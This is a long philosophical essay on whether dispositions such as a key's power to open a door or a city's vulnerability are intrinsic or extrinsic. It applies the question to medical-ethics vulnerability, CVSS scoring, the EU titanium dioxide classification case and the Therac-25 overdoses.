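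Step 2 has a more serious gap. Vetter compares joint potentialities to the resultant of several forces, but says she has no account of exactly how the individual potentialities combine. She also leaves open whether some joint potentialities do not derive from individual ones. This hardly matters for a key and a lock, since we can work out the result from their shapes. But if underived joint potentialities exist, someone could know everything about each of two objects separately and still not know what they could do together. Molnar's reduction would then fail for those objects.

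McKitrick welcomes Vetter's project but doubts that it fits any standard theory of what properties are. One such theory holds that two red apples literally share a single thing, redness, which is wholly present in each. But potentialities come in degrees. A wine glass is more breakable than a crowbar, so it is hard to see how the two could share a single breakability. This doubt concerns Vetter's claim that potentialities are the most basic properties, and one could reject that claim and still keep the three steps about the key.

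### Park: does the old key still open the door?

Park argues that the key keeps its power to open the door when the lock is changed, because it would open the door "if the new lock were replaced with the old lock". In the same way, an unbroken glass is fragile as long as it would break if a hammer struck it.

That counterfactual is true, but it is not the one that gave the key its power. These are the two, with Park's spelled out a little:

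- If somebody put the key in the door's lock and turned it, the door would open.
- If somebody put the old lock back, and then put the key in it and turned it, the door would open.

The first is true only before the locksmith's visit, while the second is true both before and after it. Park has described a different disposition by adding a step to the triggering circumstances. The glass requires no added step because the hammer blow is enough.

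The added step also proves too much, because it would give the key the power to open every door in the world that could take a K-lock. Changing the locks after a burglary would leave the burglar's key with all its powers. A better description is that the key loses the power to open the door when the lock changes, but could regain it. Bucknell quotes Sungho Choi on a similar case, a steel beam that would be fragile if it were cooled far enough. At room temperature, the beam is only disposed to become fragile. Vetter calls potentialities to acquire further potentialities *iterated*. Koslicki gives the example of liquid water, which cannot break but can turn into ice, which can.

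Park might do better to call the new lock a mask, though this would imply that every key in the street had the power to open the door all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that packing can stop a glass from breaking without removing its fragility, by blocking the process that leads from the blow to the breakage. Perhaps the wrong lock blocks the key's power in the same way, but then the K-lock must have been masking the powers of all the keys that did not fit it. Fragility still distinguishes a packed glass from a steel cup in the same packing, but if every wrong lock is a mask, the power to open this door no longer distinguishes one key from another.

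Park also objects that an extrinsic disposition would explain nothing. He quotes McKitrick's remark that some philosophers make dispositions into causes by identifying them with intrinsic properties, and that for an extrinsic disposition "that move is not an option". Park takes this as an admission that extrinsic dispositions are causally inert. It would then be mysterious how one could move a door, and we should do without it by Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not posit more than we need.

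The remark rules out only one way for a disposition to be a cause, so Park reads too much into it. Still, he is right that a hand and a piece of notched metal turn the cylinder. The power to open this particular door adds no further force. McKitrick can accept that, since her 2018 book, in UNL's summary, allows that some dispositions are not causally relevant to their manifestations. A disposition can also be useful in an explanation without adding force. To explain why the burglar took one key from the hook and left the others, we would mention the door it opened.

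Finally, Park objects that on McKitrick's account, a glass could not be fragile in a universe that contained nothing else. But it could be, because the account requires only that the glass would typically break if something struck it. Shoemaker's key is a harder case for Park. Alone in a universe, the key would still open K-locks if there were any, but it could hardly have the power to open Shoemaker's front door, because that door would not exist.

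### Contessa: an intrinsic basis for an extrinsic disposition

Park also argues that the key has its power simply because of its shape and solidity, which are intrinsic, so the power must be intrinsic too. This is the conflation that Contessa warns against in the abstract of a 2012 paper. The notches are wholly intrinsic to the key and, together with its turning, cause the door to open. But the power to open the door is extrinsic, because the key can lose it while the notches stay the same.

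The key therefore separates two roles that philosophers often give to a causal basis. Lewis's is to help cause the manifestation. Toby Handfield (2008), in *Unfinkable dispositions*, mentions another traditional role, to be the basis of the object's *having* the disposition. In a fragile glass, the molecular structure seems to play both roles. The key's notches help cause the door to open, but the key's power to open it also depends on the door having the right lock.

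In the comments on Contessa's blog post about the paper, a reader called Matteo objected that the basis should therefore include something about the lock. The relevant property might be "having a shape that corresponds to the pins in the lock on the door". Contessa replied that this phrase is just a roundabout way of picking out the key's shape. Similarly, if two people each weigh 70 kilograms, having the same mass as the other person is not a second property in addition to having a mass of 70 kilograms. Matteo answered that someone this reluctant to recognise extra properties should also be reluctant to recognise extrinsic dispositions, since the usual complaint against them is that they are parasitic on others.

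Contessa responded with a weaker claim. He believes that some statements ascribing extrinsic dispositions are true, but not that a phrase such as "the disposition to open this door when turned" names a special dispositional property. He therefore largely agrees with Molnar about what exists and with McKitrick about what we can truly say about the key. He also grants that adding the surroundings to the stimulus, as with the saw and its guard, always yields an intrinsic disposition. Whatever the locksmith does, the key stays disposed to open the door when turned in it *while the door has a K-lock*. Contessa doesn't think this threatens his view, because the original statement, without the added condition, was true before the lock changed and false afterwards.

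His distinction implies a limit to what inspection can reveal. A locksmith could measure every notch on a lost key and work out exactly which arrangement of pins it would lift. The locksmith would then know its causal basis completely, but not which door it opened or whether any lock of that kind was still in use. The person who found the key could learn more about that by trying it in doors along the street, without looking at the notches.

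## A city protected from outside: is it vulnerable?

A city can lose its vulnerability without changing internally, just as a key can lose its power to open a door in another of McKitrick's examples. McKitrick counts something as vulnerable "if it is disposed to suffer harm as a result of an attack". At first the city has no air defences, and bombers could destroy it. Engineers then build a system beyond the city limits that shoots down every hostile aircraft before it arrives. The streets, buildings and people stay the same, so the later city is a duplicate of the earlier one. But only the earlier city would suffer harm if bombers attacked, so McKitrick concludes that vulnerability is an extrinsic disposition.

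Suppose also that the system stands on foreign soil and belongs to another state. That state could switch it off tonight, and the city would be vulnerable again by morning. Surveyors could not detect this change by examining the city's buildings.

Vulnerability has all four marks of a disposition. Its manifestation is harm, its triggering circumstance is an attack, and McKitrick defines it with a phrase of the form "the disposition to...". The counterfactual, that the city would be harmed if attacked, is true before the engineers arrive and false afterwards. Vetter gives an example that doesn't need futuristic weapons, a person who is vulnerable in a dark alley at night but not on the High Street in daylight.

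### Removing a vulnerability or masking it

A rival description of the city uses Mark Johnston's idea of a mask. A glass packed in styrofoam wouldn't break if struck, but it is still fragile, because the packing doesn't change the glass. Alexander Bird calls such things "antidotes", since an antidote stops a poison from killing someone without making the poison any less poisonous. Lewis's circuit-breaker is not a mask, because it prevents the electrocution by making the wire no longer live.

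On this description, the defended city is as vulnerable as ever, and the foreign missiles protect it as packing protects a fragile object. If that is right, the duplicates do not differ in vulnerability, and McKitrick's example fails.

Park defends this view with three arguments. The first is that a thing can have a disposition without manifesting it, so the city can be vulnerable even if it never suffers harm. That is true, but it only shows that the defended city *could* still be vulnerable. McKitrick readily calls an undefended city vulnerable even if nobody attacks it and it stays unharmed.

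Park's second argument is that a counterfactual is true of the defended city: "if the defense system were destroyed, the city would be vulnerable". But McKitrick would accept this counterfactual. It means that the city would be vulnerable in other circumstances, as one would expect of a city that is not vulnerable now. Park made the same mistake about the key and the old lock.

The third argument is better. Park compares bombs striking a city with a hammer striking a glass. Each object breaks because of its own structure, so if fragility is intrinsic, vulnerability should be too. This is convincing if the stimulus is bombs landing on the city. Two duplicate cities would burn equally well if bombs landed on them, and a system that keeps bombs from landing doesn't change that, just as putting a glass on a high shelf doesn't make it less fragile. However, McKitrick's stimulus is an attack, which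 begins when the bombers set out, and the defended city can be attacked in that sense any number of times without harm. So Park has shown that the disposition to burn when bombed is intrinsic, but McKitrick described a different disposition.

### From the packed glass to all dispositions

David Armstrong had a general argument that could rescue the masking description. Filled in with the packed glass, it goes like this:

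1. A packed glass is still fragile, although it would not break if struck.
2. The surroundings that affect whether it breaks, such as the blow and the lack of packing, all belong to the circumstances in which fragility manifests.
3. A thing can have a disposition while the circumstances of its manifestation are absent.
4. Therefore, whether a thing has a disposition does not depend on its surroundings at all, but only on its intrinsic properties.

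McKitrick objects that this argument begs the question. Step 2 may be true of fragility, but the conclusion is about every disposition, so step 2 has to be true of every disposition too. If we assume that surroundings only ever matter to the *manifestation*, we are already assuming that they never matter to whether a thing *has* the disposition, which is what the two sides disagree about.

McKitrick supports the objection with the example of Bill Clinton, who is recognisable. People recognise him when, for example, he is out in public without a disguise. His fame isn't a passing circumstance like that, but it depends on other people, and without it he would not be recognisable, however distinctive his face.

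A follower of David Armstrong could respond by counting Clinton's fame as part of the circumstances in which he is recognised. Clinton would then be disposed to be recognised when seen *by people who know his face from the news*, and an unknown duplicate would share that disposition. This response is always available, as it was with the saw and its guard. But it makes step 2 true only because of how we have agreed to describe dispositions. McKitrick is in a similar position, because the story of the city doesn't show that the missiles are a condition of having the vulnerability rather than of manifesting it. The example of the packed glass doesn't settle the dispute.

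### Lewis's two answers

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, who defend the simple conditional analysis, deny that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They accept only that it is disposed to break when struck without the packing. On their view, the protected city is not disposed to suffer harm if attacked, but it is disposed to suffer harm if attacked while its defences are down.

This supports McKitrick's view more than the masking view. An unpacked duplicate of the glass is certainly disposed to break when struck, so if the packed one isn't, the simple disposition is extrinsic. The drawback is that a very familiar example of an intrinsic disposition then depends on whether the glass is packed. Choi and Gundersen can reduce this problem by saying that when a removal firm writes "fragile" on the box, the word refers to the complex disposition, which the packing doesn't change.

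Lewis ought to reject their view, since he used the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis to argue that the sorcerer's protected glass is fragile. But when he discusses antidotes in *Finkish Dispositions*, he recommends something very similar, which is to define a poison as a substance disposed to cause death if ingested *without its antidote*. He suspects that the choice between this definition and talk of masks is only a matter of "book-keeping", but he prefers the definition. He points out that even someone who talks of masks will want to say that poisons have this more complex disposition too.

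The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a tension in Lewis's view. If he treats the packed glass as he treats the poison, he can avoid the problem of masks by denying that the glass is disposed to break when struck. But an unpacked duplicate of the glass does have that disposition, and Lewis holds that duplicates have the same dispositions.

Another of Lewis's examples makes the tension even plainer. A character called the Hater of Styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish that he hears being struck. Lewis writes that when the Hater is within earshot, the dishes "are disposed to end up broken if struck". A dish out of earshot doesn't have that disposition, even if it is an exact duplicate of one that does. Lewis was making a different point, about whether such dishes count as fragile, and he may have been speaking loosely. Still, he found it natural to describe a dish's disposition in a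 way that contradicts his thesis.

Lewis's direct argument that dispositions must have an intrinsic basis is the story of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt. Lewis insists that the disposition protecting Willie belongs to his brother, who has the muscles and the temper. By the same reasoning, the power to shoot down bombers belongs to the missiles and not to the city. That seems right, but McKitrick never credited the city with that power. The question was whether the city has lost a weakness, which we can't settle by knowing who owns the protection. Lewis himself begins the story by saying that Willie "is a dangerous man to mess with", and anyone thinking of picking a fight with Willie would have good reason to believe it.

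Lewis accepts that if physicists discovered that an electron's negative charge depended on the state of some surrounding medium, his requirement would commit him to saying that electrons are not disposed to repel one another. He thinks this awkward result is better than saying the wrong thing about Willie. McKitrick doesn't have to make this choice, because her view allows an electron to have a disposition that depends partly on its surroundings.

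### Degrees of vulnerability

Vetter thinks a city's potentiality to be harmed comes in degrees, so it is too simple to treat the city as either vulnerable or not, as we have so far. On her view, a wall lowers the degree, but the city behind it still has some potentiality to be harmed, and probably no surroundings could reduce this to nothing. We call a city "vulnerable", as we call a glass "fragile", only when the degree is high enough.

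The city and its surroundings have a joint potentiality for the city to suffer harm. On Vetter's account of the key, the city's own extrinsic potentiality gets its degree from this joint one, so the two have the same degree. When a glass is packed in styrofoam, the styrofoam's capacity to absorb force detracts from the glass's potentiality to break. The glass and styrofoam together then have only a low degree of potentiality for the glass to break, though the glass by itself has as high a degree as before.

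An imperfect defence shows why vulnerability needs degrees. Suppose the missiles have a 90% chance of stopping each bomber, independently of the others. A single bomber then has a 10% chance of getting through, but if ten come, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The city is fairly safe from one bomber and much less safe from ten, so a single figure for its vulnerability would have to assume a particular attack. Vetter admits that it is difficult to assign degrees to potentialities outside the standard examples.

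Vetter also accepts that the masking view is partly right, since a person's potentiality to be harmed seems, in some sense, to stay the same wherever they walk. Vetter asks whether people have two potentialities to be harmed, one intrinsic and the other varying with their surroundings, but leaves the question open. If there are two, there may be many more, since the glass could have a different extrinsic potentiality to break for each collection of objects around it. Another option is that the two have different manifestations, so that vulnerability is a disposition to be harmed *in one's current circumstances*.

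Either option would let Park and McKitrick both be right, about different dispositions. We would still need to say which surroundings count. The word "vulnerable" doesn't specify any, whereas "the power to open this door" names the door. The city's safety depends on the missiles, and the missiles depend on a power station, a treaty and the outcome of the next foreign election. According to Pickup, Vetter's later book includes the city among its examples of extrinsic potentialities and gives "it depends" as the answer to what such potentialities depend on.

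### What to tell someone who asks whether the city is safe

McKitrick and Park would both expect the city to survive an attack tonight and to burn if the defences fail. They disagree about which of these facts the word "vulnerable" refers to, and people who rely on the word may need to know either one.

A family deciding whether to sleep in the city needs to know what would happen if bombers came tonight. If officials told them that the city was highly vulnerable without mentioning the missiles, they might flee for nothing. A council deciding whether to build shelters needs to know what would happen without the missiles, and if officials told it that the city was not vulnerable, it might cancel the shelters or let the treaty with the neighbouring state lapse. This second mistake is easy to make because a working mask leaves no sign of what it masks. Interlocks on early radiation machines,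 for example, hid a fault in the machines' software.

It is therefore safest to state the condition, as with the saw, and say that the city would survive an air attack *while the neighbour's missiles are working*.

### Are people vulnerable by nature?

A similar dispute arises in medical ethics because research guidelines tell doctors and scientists to take special care with vulnerable people. In *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability* (2017), Frédérick Armstrong describes two camps. One holds that vulnerability is part of being human, since everybody has a body that can be injured and needs that can go unmet. The other holds that people are vulnerable only when their situation puts them at particular risk.

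The standard objection to the view that everyone is vulnerable is that it entitles everyone to special attention, which is then no longer special. Those who hold that view object in turn that if we treat vulnerability as only a matter of circumstances, we may come to see it as a defect to eliminate and overlook how far everyone depends on other people. Some writers add that love and care involve a kind of vulnerability that nobody should want to remove.

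Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds responded by sorting vulnerability by its sources. Some sources are inherent, such as the need for food. Others are situational, and some of those are "pathogenic", meaning they come from abuse or injustice. Frédérick Armstrong finds this classification useful, but doubts that a single concept can cover both the mere possibility of harm and an increased likelihood of it.

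In 2014 Angela Martin, Nicolas Tavaglione and Samia Hurst argued that vulnerability is an intrinsic disposition that everyone has, and that circumstances only make it more or less likely to manifest. On this view a bodyguard makes harm less likely without making anyone less vulnerable, just as packing makes a glass less likely to break without making it less fragile. They used this single concept to argue that everyone is owed some consideration and that those who are more likely to be wronged are owed special protection.

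Frédérick Armstrong points out that these authors cite McKitrick for the claim that vulnerability is a disposition, although McKitrick says it is an extrinsic one. In his own counterexample, patients have an interest in speaking to their doctors in their native language. In a town where everybody speaks the same language, nobody is vulnerable to being treated in a foreign one. A patient who moves to a hospital where no one speaks their language becomes vulnerable in this way, although neither they nor their interests have changed.

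Martin and colleagues could reply that the patient was vulnerable all along, with a likelihood of harm close to zero. Frédérick Armstrong doubts that a likelihood so low counts as vulnerability. The two sides would disagree about how likely harm must be before the word "vulnerable" applies, and Vetter's account would lead us to expect this kind of disagreement.

His glass example is stronger. A glass is equally fragile in a padded box and at the edge of a table, but it seems natural to call it vulnerable only at the edge of the table. A plastic cup would not be vulnerable in either place. So vulnerability requires a certain intrinsic makeup, but that makeup is not enough. The example also supports McKitrick's view, because it suggests that the masking description fits "fragile" better than "vulnerable".

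His case has two weak points. He relies on McKitrick's city to refute the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis but does not discuss the masking reply at length. He also concedes that some vulnerability, such as to a brain aneurysm, seems to depend wholly on a person's body. He sets this aside as morally uninteresting because, he says, nobody can predict or prevent it. But doctors can find some aneurysms on a scan and treat them before they burst, so the exception matters more than he allows.

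How a hospital describes vulnerability may still influence what it does. The bioethicist Florencia Luna warns that treating vulnerability as a permanent feature of a group can stigmatise its members and make their situation look natural. A hospital that blames its own lack of interpreters for patients' vulnerability is more likely to hire some. The intrinsic view is also compatible with hiring interpreters, though, because its defenders want to change the circumstances that make harm likely too.

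### One software flaw, two scores

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Security teams rate these flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by the non-profit FIRST. Version 3.1 has a Base score for the "intrinsic qualities" of a flaw that are constant "across user environments", and a separate Environmental score for its severity at a particular site.

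Take a flaw that is easy to exploit over a network, without a password or any action by a user, and that gives the attacker complete control of the data and the machine. The formula, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, adds a number for impact to a number for exploitability. Each of the three kinds of harm (to confidentiality, integrity and availability) has a weight of 0.56 when it is high. The weights for exploitability are 0.85 for network access, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for needing no privileges and 0.85 for needing no user:

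- Impact: 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87
- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which the standard rounds up to 9.8, a "critical" score.

Now suppose that one site runs the same software on a machine with no network connection, so that an attacker would have to reach the machine physically. The weight for access falls from 0.85 to 0.20. If the site leaves the optional adjustments at their neutral values, nothing else changes:

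- Impact: 5.87, as before
- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91

The sum is now 6.79, which rounds up to 6.8, a "medium" score. The two copies of the program are bit-for-bit identical, so the three-point difference is due entirely to their surroundings.

Because the formula adds the two numbers, making a flaw harder to reach can lower this score but cannot bring it below 5.87. Isolation reduces the score without eliminating it, much as Vetter says of the walled city. Surroundings can bring the score to zero only by eliminating the impact. If a breach at a particular site would do no harm, the formula gives 0, however easy the attack is.

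The Base score is less intrinsic than its name suggests. A flaw can be exploited "over a network" only where there is a network, so a score of 9.8 measures severity in an assumed environment. McKitrick's definition of mass is similar, since it assumes a gravitational field of fixed strength.

Version 4.0, the newest that NVD lists, is more explicit about the assumption. Its specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, combines the Base score with default values that "assume the highest severity" for threats and environment. Users can replace these defaults with facts about their own site. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* calls the result of using the defaults a "worst-case severity" and strongly recommends replacing them. *Prioritizing patching*, from the security company Sophos, explains that the new version also rates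 harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately, so an assessor has to decide where the vulnerable system ends.

NVD does not supply Environmental scores, though it offers a calculator for them. Its staff can analyse a flaw without knowing which affected machines are connected to a network. Only the people at each site can find that out, and their answer holds only until the connections change.

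## Titanium dioxide: a court asks whether a hazard is intrinsic

The "intrinsic qualities" behind a CVSS score have no legal force, but EU chemicals law also uses the word "intrinsic", and there it can help decide a court case. Between 2020 and 2025, makers and users of titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paint, paper, medicines and toys, fought the European Commission over whether some powders of the pigment have an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer.

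### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a harm that a substance can do. The risk is how likely that harm is, given who is exposed to the substance and to how much of it. Drain cleaner is equally corrosive in a locked cupboard and on a kitchen floor, but it is far more likely to burn a child on the floor. A hazard is therefore a disposition, while the risk also depends on how likely the stimulus is.

Under Regulation 1272/2008, the EU classifies chemicals by hazard, and suppliers must label them accordingly. A national authority or a company proposes a classification, a committee of scientists at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gives an opinion, and the Commission decides. A carcinogen can be known (category 1A), presumed (1B) or suspected (2). ALTIUS's *Titanium dioxide* (2025), a law firm's account of the case, explains that the category depends on the strength of the evidence, so a suspected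 carcinogen is not necessarily a weak one. In every category, the substance must have an intrinsic property of causing cancer, but the regulation does not define "intrinsic".

Classifying by hazard is practical because regulators can do it before anyone knows how a substance will be used. A pigment factory may sell the same powder to a paint company, a paper mill and a toymaker, and nobody at ECHA can know how much dust each customer's workers will breathe. But scientists can find out what the powder does to rats. If the hazard is intrinsic, what they learn from one sample is true of every exact copy, wherever it goes, and each workplace can then estimate its own risk. But the label doesn't show how much danger anyone is in. ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017) acknowledges that the classification ignores how likely people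 are to be exposed.

### Rats with overloaded lungs

In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's committee gave the most weight to two studies in which rats breathed the dust for two years.

In 1985 Lee and colleagues exposed rats to three concentrations of titanium dioxide for six hours a day. Only the highest, 250 milligrams per cubic metre of air, produced extra tumours. At that level 25 of 151 rats developed benign lung tumours, compared with 2 of 156 rats that breathed clean air. In 1995 Heinrich and colleagues used much finer particles at about 10 milligrams per cubic metre, for 18 hours a day. Thirteen of 100 female rats developed a malignant tumour called an adenocarcinoma, compared with 1 of 217 in clean air.

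The dust causes these tumours by building up in the lungs, not by dissolving and poisoning cells. Cells called macrophages swallow dust and clear it from the lungs. When they contain too much, they slow down and eventually stop, a condition toxicologists call lung overload. The dust then stays and the lung becomes inflamed. Prolonged inflammation releases reactive forms of oxygen that can damage the DNA of nearby cells, which may lead to tumours. Heinrich's rats needed about a year to clear half of the dust in their lungs, compared with two or three months for the rats in clean air. The committee accepted that many other dusts that barely dissolve have the same effect.

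It then had to decide how much overload would make a study useless as a guide to humans. In a model that the toxicologist Paul Morrow proposed in 1988, clearance slows when dust fills 6% of the macrophages' volume and almost stops at 60%. The committee treated anything beyond 60% as excessive. A rat's macrophages have a total volume of about 25 cubic millimetres, so the limit is 15 cubic millimetres of dust. ECHA took the density of titanium dioxide to be 4.3 milligrams per cubic millimetre:

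- The limit: 15 × 4.3 ≈ 65 milligrams of dust per rat
- Lee's rats at the highest concentration: 665 milligrams, about ten times the limit
- Heinrich's rats: about 40 milligrams, which fills roughly 40% of the macrophages' volume

The committee therefore gave Lee's study little weight and relied mainly on Heinrich's. It also considered studies of people, the largest of which covered about 15,000 European workers and found no relationship between the amount of dust they had breathed and deaths from lung cancer. The committee said that these workers' average exposure was below 0.7 milligrams per cubic metre, and that such studies could easily miss a weak effect. So the powder might have a disposition to cause cancer even if it had never caused cancer in a worker.

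In 2017 the committee recommended classifying titanium dioxide as a "suspected" carcinogen, rather than a "presumed" one as France had proposed. The Commission adopted the committee's recommendation in a regulation dated 4 October 2019. The classification covered titanium dioxide powder if at least 1% of it consisted of particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

### The General Court's two objections

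The companies sued in the General Court, the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification on two grounds, which the CJEU press release *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) summarises.

The first ground concerned the density. A single solid particle has a density of 4.3, but very fine particles clump together with gaps between them, so a milligram of clumps takes up more room in a lung. The committee knew this happens but did not allow for it in its calculation. On the committee's figures, the 40 milligrams in Heinrich's rats would exceed its own 60% limit if the clumps had a density below about 2.7 (40 ÷ 15), which would make the lung load in its main study excessive. The General Court held that the committee's findings on overload were implausible,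 and that the Commission had made a "manifest error" by relying on them.

The second ground was that the Commission had classified a hazard that was not intrinsic. The judges took "intrinsic" literally, to mean the "properties which a substance has in and of itself". They found that titanium dioxide posed this hazard only as particles small enough to inhale, in a certain form, physical state, size and quantity, and only in overloaded lungs.

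They also relied on a concession by ECHA's committee, which had written in its opinion that the way the dust causes tumours could not count as "intrinsic toxicity" in a classical sense. But the committee meant that the damage came from solid particles rather than dissolved titanium dioxide. Elsewhere in the opinion, ECHA called the toxicity a basic property of the inhaled particles and concluded that it was relevant for classification.

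### What the higher court left undecided

France and the Commission appealed to the higher court, the Court of Justice. In February 2025 its adviser in the case, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, recommended that it overturn the judgment. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals instead, but it did not endorse everything the General Court had held:

| Question | General Court, 2022 | Court of Justice, 2025 |
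|---|---|---|
| Was Heinrich's study decisive for the committee's opinion? | Yes | Agreed |
| Did the committee fail to take account of clumping? | Yes | Agreed, and upheld the annulment for this reason |
| Was the committee's density figure appropriate? | No | Held that judges should not have decided this |
| Did the hazard count as an intrinsic property? | No | Did not decide |

*EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, by the campaign group foodwatch, calls the result contradictory because the Court of Justice found that the General Court had exceeded its powers and still upheld the annulment. The two findings are compatible, because a judge can see that scientists left something out of a calculation without knowing the right answer. But it is hard to separate finding an omission from judging the science, since a judge needs to know some science to see that clumping matters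 at all. ALTIUS similarly argues that finding an error often means engaging with the considerations that determine the correct result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), mentions the question about "intrinsic" only in a footnote. The General Court had included that ground for completeness, and the annulment would stand without it, so the Court of Justice saw no need to examine the arguments. Lawyers for the winning side claim, in a press release on Mondaq, that the General Court's interpretation therefore "remains valid". No court has overruled it, but the Court of Justice did not approve it either, and the Advocate General had argued for a different interpretation.

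### Is the dose part of the stimulus?

One sack of the powder is sealed in a warehouse, and a worker is about to empty an identical sack in an unventilated shed. The risk is clearly greater in the shed, but whether the hazard is also greater depends on how we treat the dose.

If the dose is part of the stimulus, the hazard is a disposition to cause lung tumours *when an animal inhales enough powder to overload its lungs*. Both sacks have that disposition, so the hazard passes the duplicate test and is intrinsic. If the dose is instead a condition of having the hazard, the hazard is extrinsic, because the sealed sack is not carcinogenic and the sack in the shed becomes carcinogenic once the worker has inhaled enough of its powder.

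The dose is better treated as part of the stimulus than as a condition for having the disposition. A glass breaks only if something strikes it hard enough, and a trace of cyanide does no harm, but we still consider the glass fragile and cyanide poisonous. If needing a certain quantity made a hazard extrinsic, hardly any poison would be intrinsically poisonous. Making the dose a condition for having the disposition would also erase the difference between hazard and risk. Whether a sack was hazardous would depend on who was going to breathe its contents, so a label attached at the factory could become false when the sack was moved to another building.

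The Commission's own wording made the wrong reading more likely. The General Court of the European Union's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022) reproduces a note that the Commission attached to the classification. According to the note, "the carcinogenic hazard of this substance arises when respirable dust is inhaled" in quantities that significantly impair the lungs' ability to clear particles. Taken literally, this means a sealed sack of the powder presents no hazard. It would have been clearer to write that the powder can cause cancer if someone inhales that much of it.

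Still, intrinsic hazards are very easy to find if we add conditions to the stimulus, as with the saw and its guard. Water is disposed to drown anyone who inhales enough of it. Companies objected similarly when ECHA consulted the public, saying that if titanium dioxide needed a cancer label, so would every insoluble solid. The duplicate test cannot answer this objection, because it determines only whether a disposition is intrinsic, not whether it deserves a label.

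To decide that, regulators also have to limit the stimulus to doses that are relevant to people. The 60% threshold was one such limit. The committee had a reason not to insist on much lower doses, since heavily exposed coal miners had carried as much dust per gram of lung as rats carry only when their lungs are badly overloaded. The density error could have put Heinrich's rats over the 60% limit, so it was also a mistake about the stimulus and could undermine the classification even if the hazard was intrinsic.

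### The powder or the substance?

The General Court also mentioned the particles' size, form and physical state. These are properties of the powder itself, so an exact copy would share them in any surroundings. A solid block of titanium dioxide does not have the same hazard, because nobody can inhale it, but a block is not a duplicate of a powder. Grinding the block would give it the hazard by changing it internally. *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide's classification as "probably carcinogenic when inhaled"*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), gives particle toxicity as an example of a context-dependent effect. By the duplicate test, that is a mistake, because the effect needs a lung only to manifest, as does every other effect of an inhaled poison.

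The General Court may have been asking a different question. It was concerned with the *substance* titanium dioxide, which is not always a fine powder. A property that a substance has "in and of itself" could be one that it has because of its chemical composition. On that interpretation, causing tumours is not an intrinsic property of titanium dioxide if many other dusts cause them in the same way. This would explain how the court distinguished earlier classifications in which particle size had mattered. It said that properties specific to the substances had still been decisive in those cases.

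But a property can be common to many substances without being extrinsic. Glass and china are both fragile, and neither owes its fragility to the other. Defining intrinsic properties by chemical composition alone also leaves out too much. The committee expected titanium dioxide fibres to behave very differently in the lungs from the rounder grains in the rat studies, despite their identical formula. According to *Titanium Dioxide (E171)*, an article by the law firm CMS, the Advocate General argued that "intrinsic properties" should cover physical characteristics as well as composition. That reading is closer to the philosophers' test, and it better suits the purpose of a warning label, since the person opening the sack will breathe particles of a particular size and shape.

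The companies' strongest point is about what the law should classify. If almost any fine, insoluble dust can cause these tumours, a label on titanium dioxide alone could lead a buyer to switch to an unlabelled dust with the same hazard. The International Agency for Research on Cancer avoids this problem with outdoor air pollution by classifying particulate matter as carcinogenic whatever its composition. Regulators who wanted to do the same for industrial dusts would have to fit a general hazard of fine particles into a law that classifies chemicals by substance.

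## Reused software: the Therac radiation machines and the Ariane rockets

Anyone can copy a program exactly, and engineers often reuse old software in new machines. Years of safe use in one machine don't guarantee that the software will be safe in another. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Both relied partly on software from earlier machines, where it had done no such harm.

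### A typing mistake in Tyler, Texas

A medical linear accelerator produces a beam of electrons. Doctors treat shallow tumours with the electrons themselves and deeper ones with X-rays, which the machine makes by firing the electrons at a target. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain why a machine that can do both is dangerous. A turntable in the Therac-25 moved different equipment into the beam for each treatment. For electrons, this was a set of magnets that spread the beam. For X-rays, it was the target and a filter that evened out the beam but absorbed most of it, so X-ray treatment needed a current about 100 times as strong. If the machine used the X-ray current with the turntable in the electron position, a patient would get far too much radiation.

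The software had to make sure that the current and the turntable matched. On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription was for electrons, then went back and corrected it. Inside the program, this is what happened:

1. When the operator first reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the part of the program that read the keyboard set a flag to show that data entry was complete. It also stored the chosen mode and energy in two bytes of shared memory.
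2. A routine called Datent read one of the two bytes, looked up the machine's settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
3. During those eight seconds, a delay routine ran several times. Part of its job was to look for corrections, but it looked only while a second flag was set, and it cleared that flag itself at the end of its first run. After that, it missed every correction.
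4. Before the eight seconds were up, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. A separate task read the other byte and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. Once the magnets were ready, Datent found the first flag still set and let the program move on. The settings it had looked up were still the ones for X-rays.

The screen now showed an electron treatment, and the program appears to have had no check that the turntable agreed with the settings. When the operator turned on the beam, the machine soon stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". Its display showed only 6 of the 202 requested units as delivered, because the beam had overwhelmed its measuring instruments. Used to harmless stops, the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose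 of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre wide. The patient died five months later.

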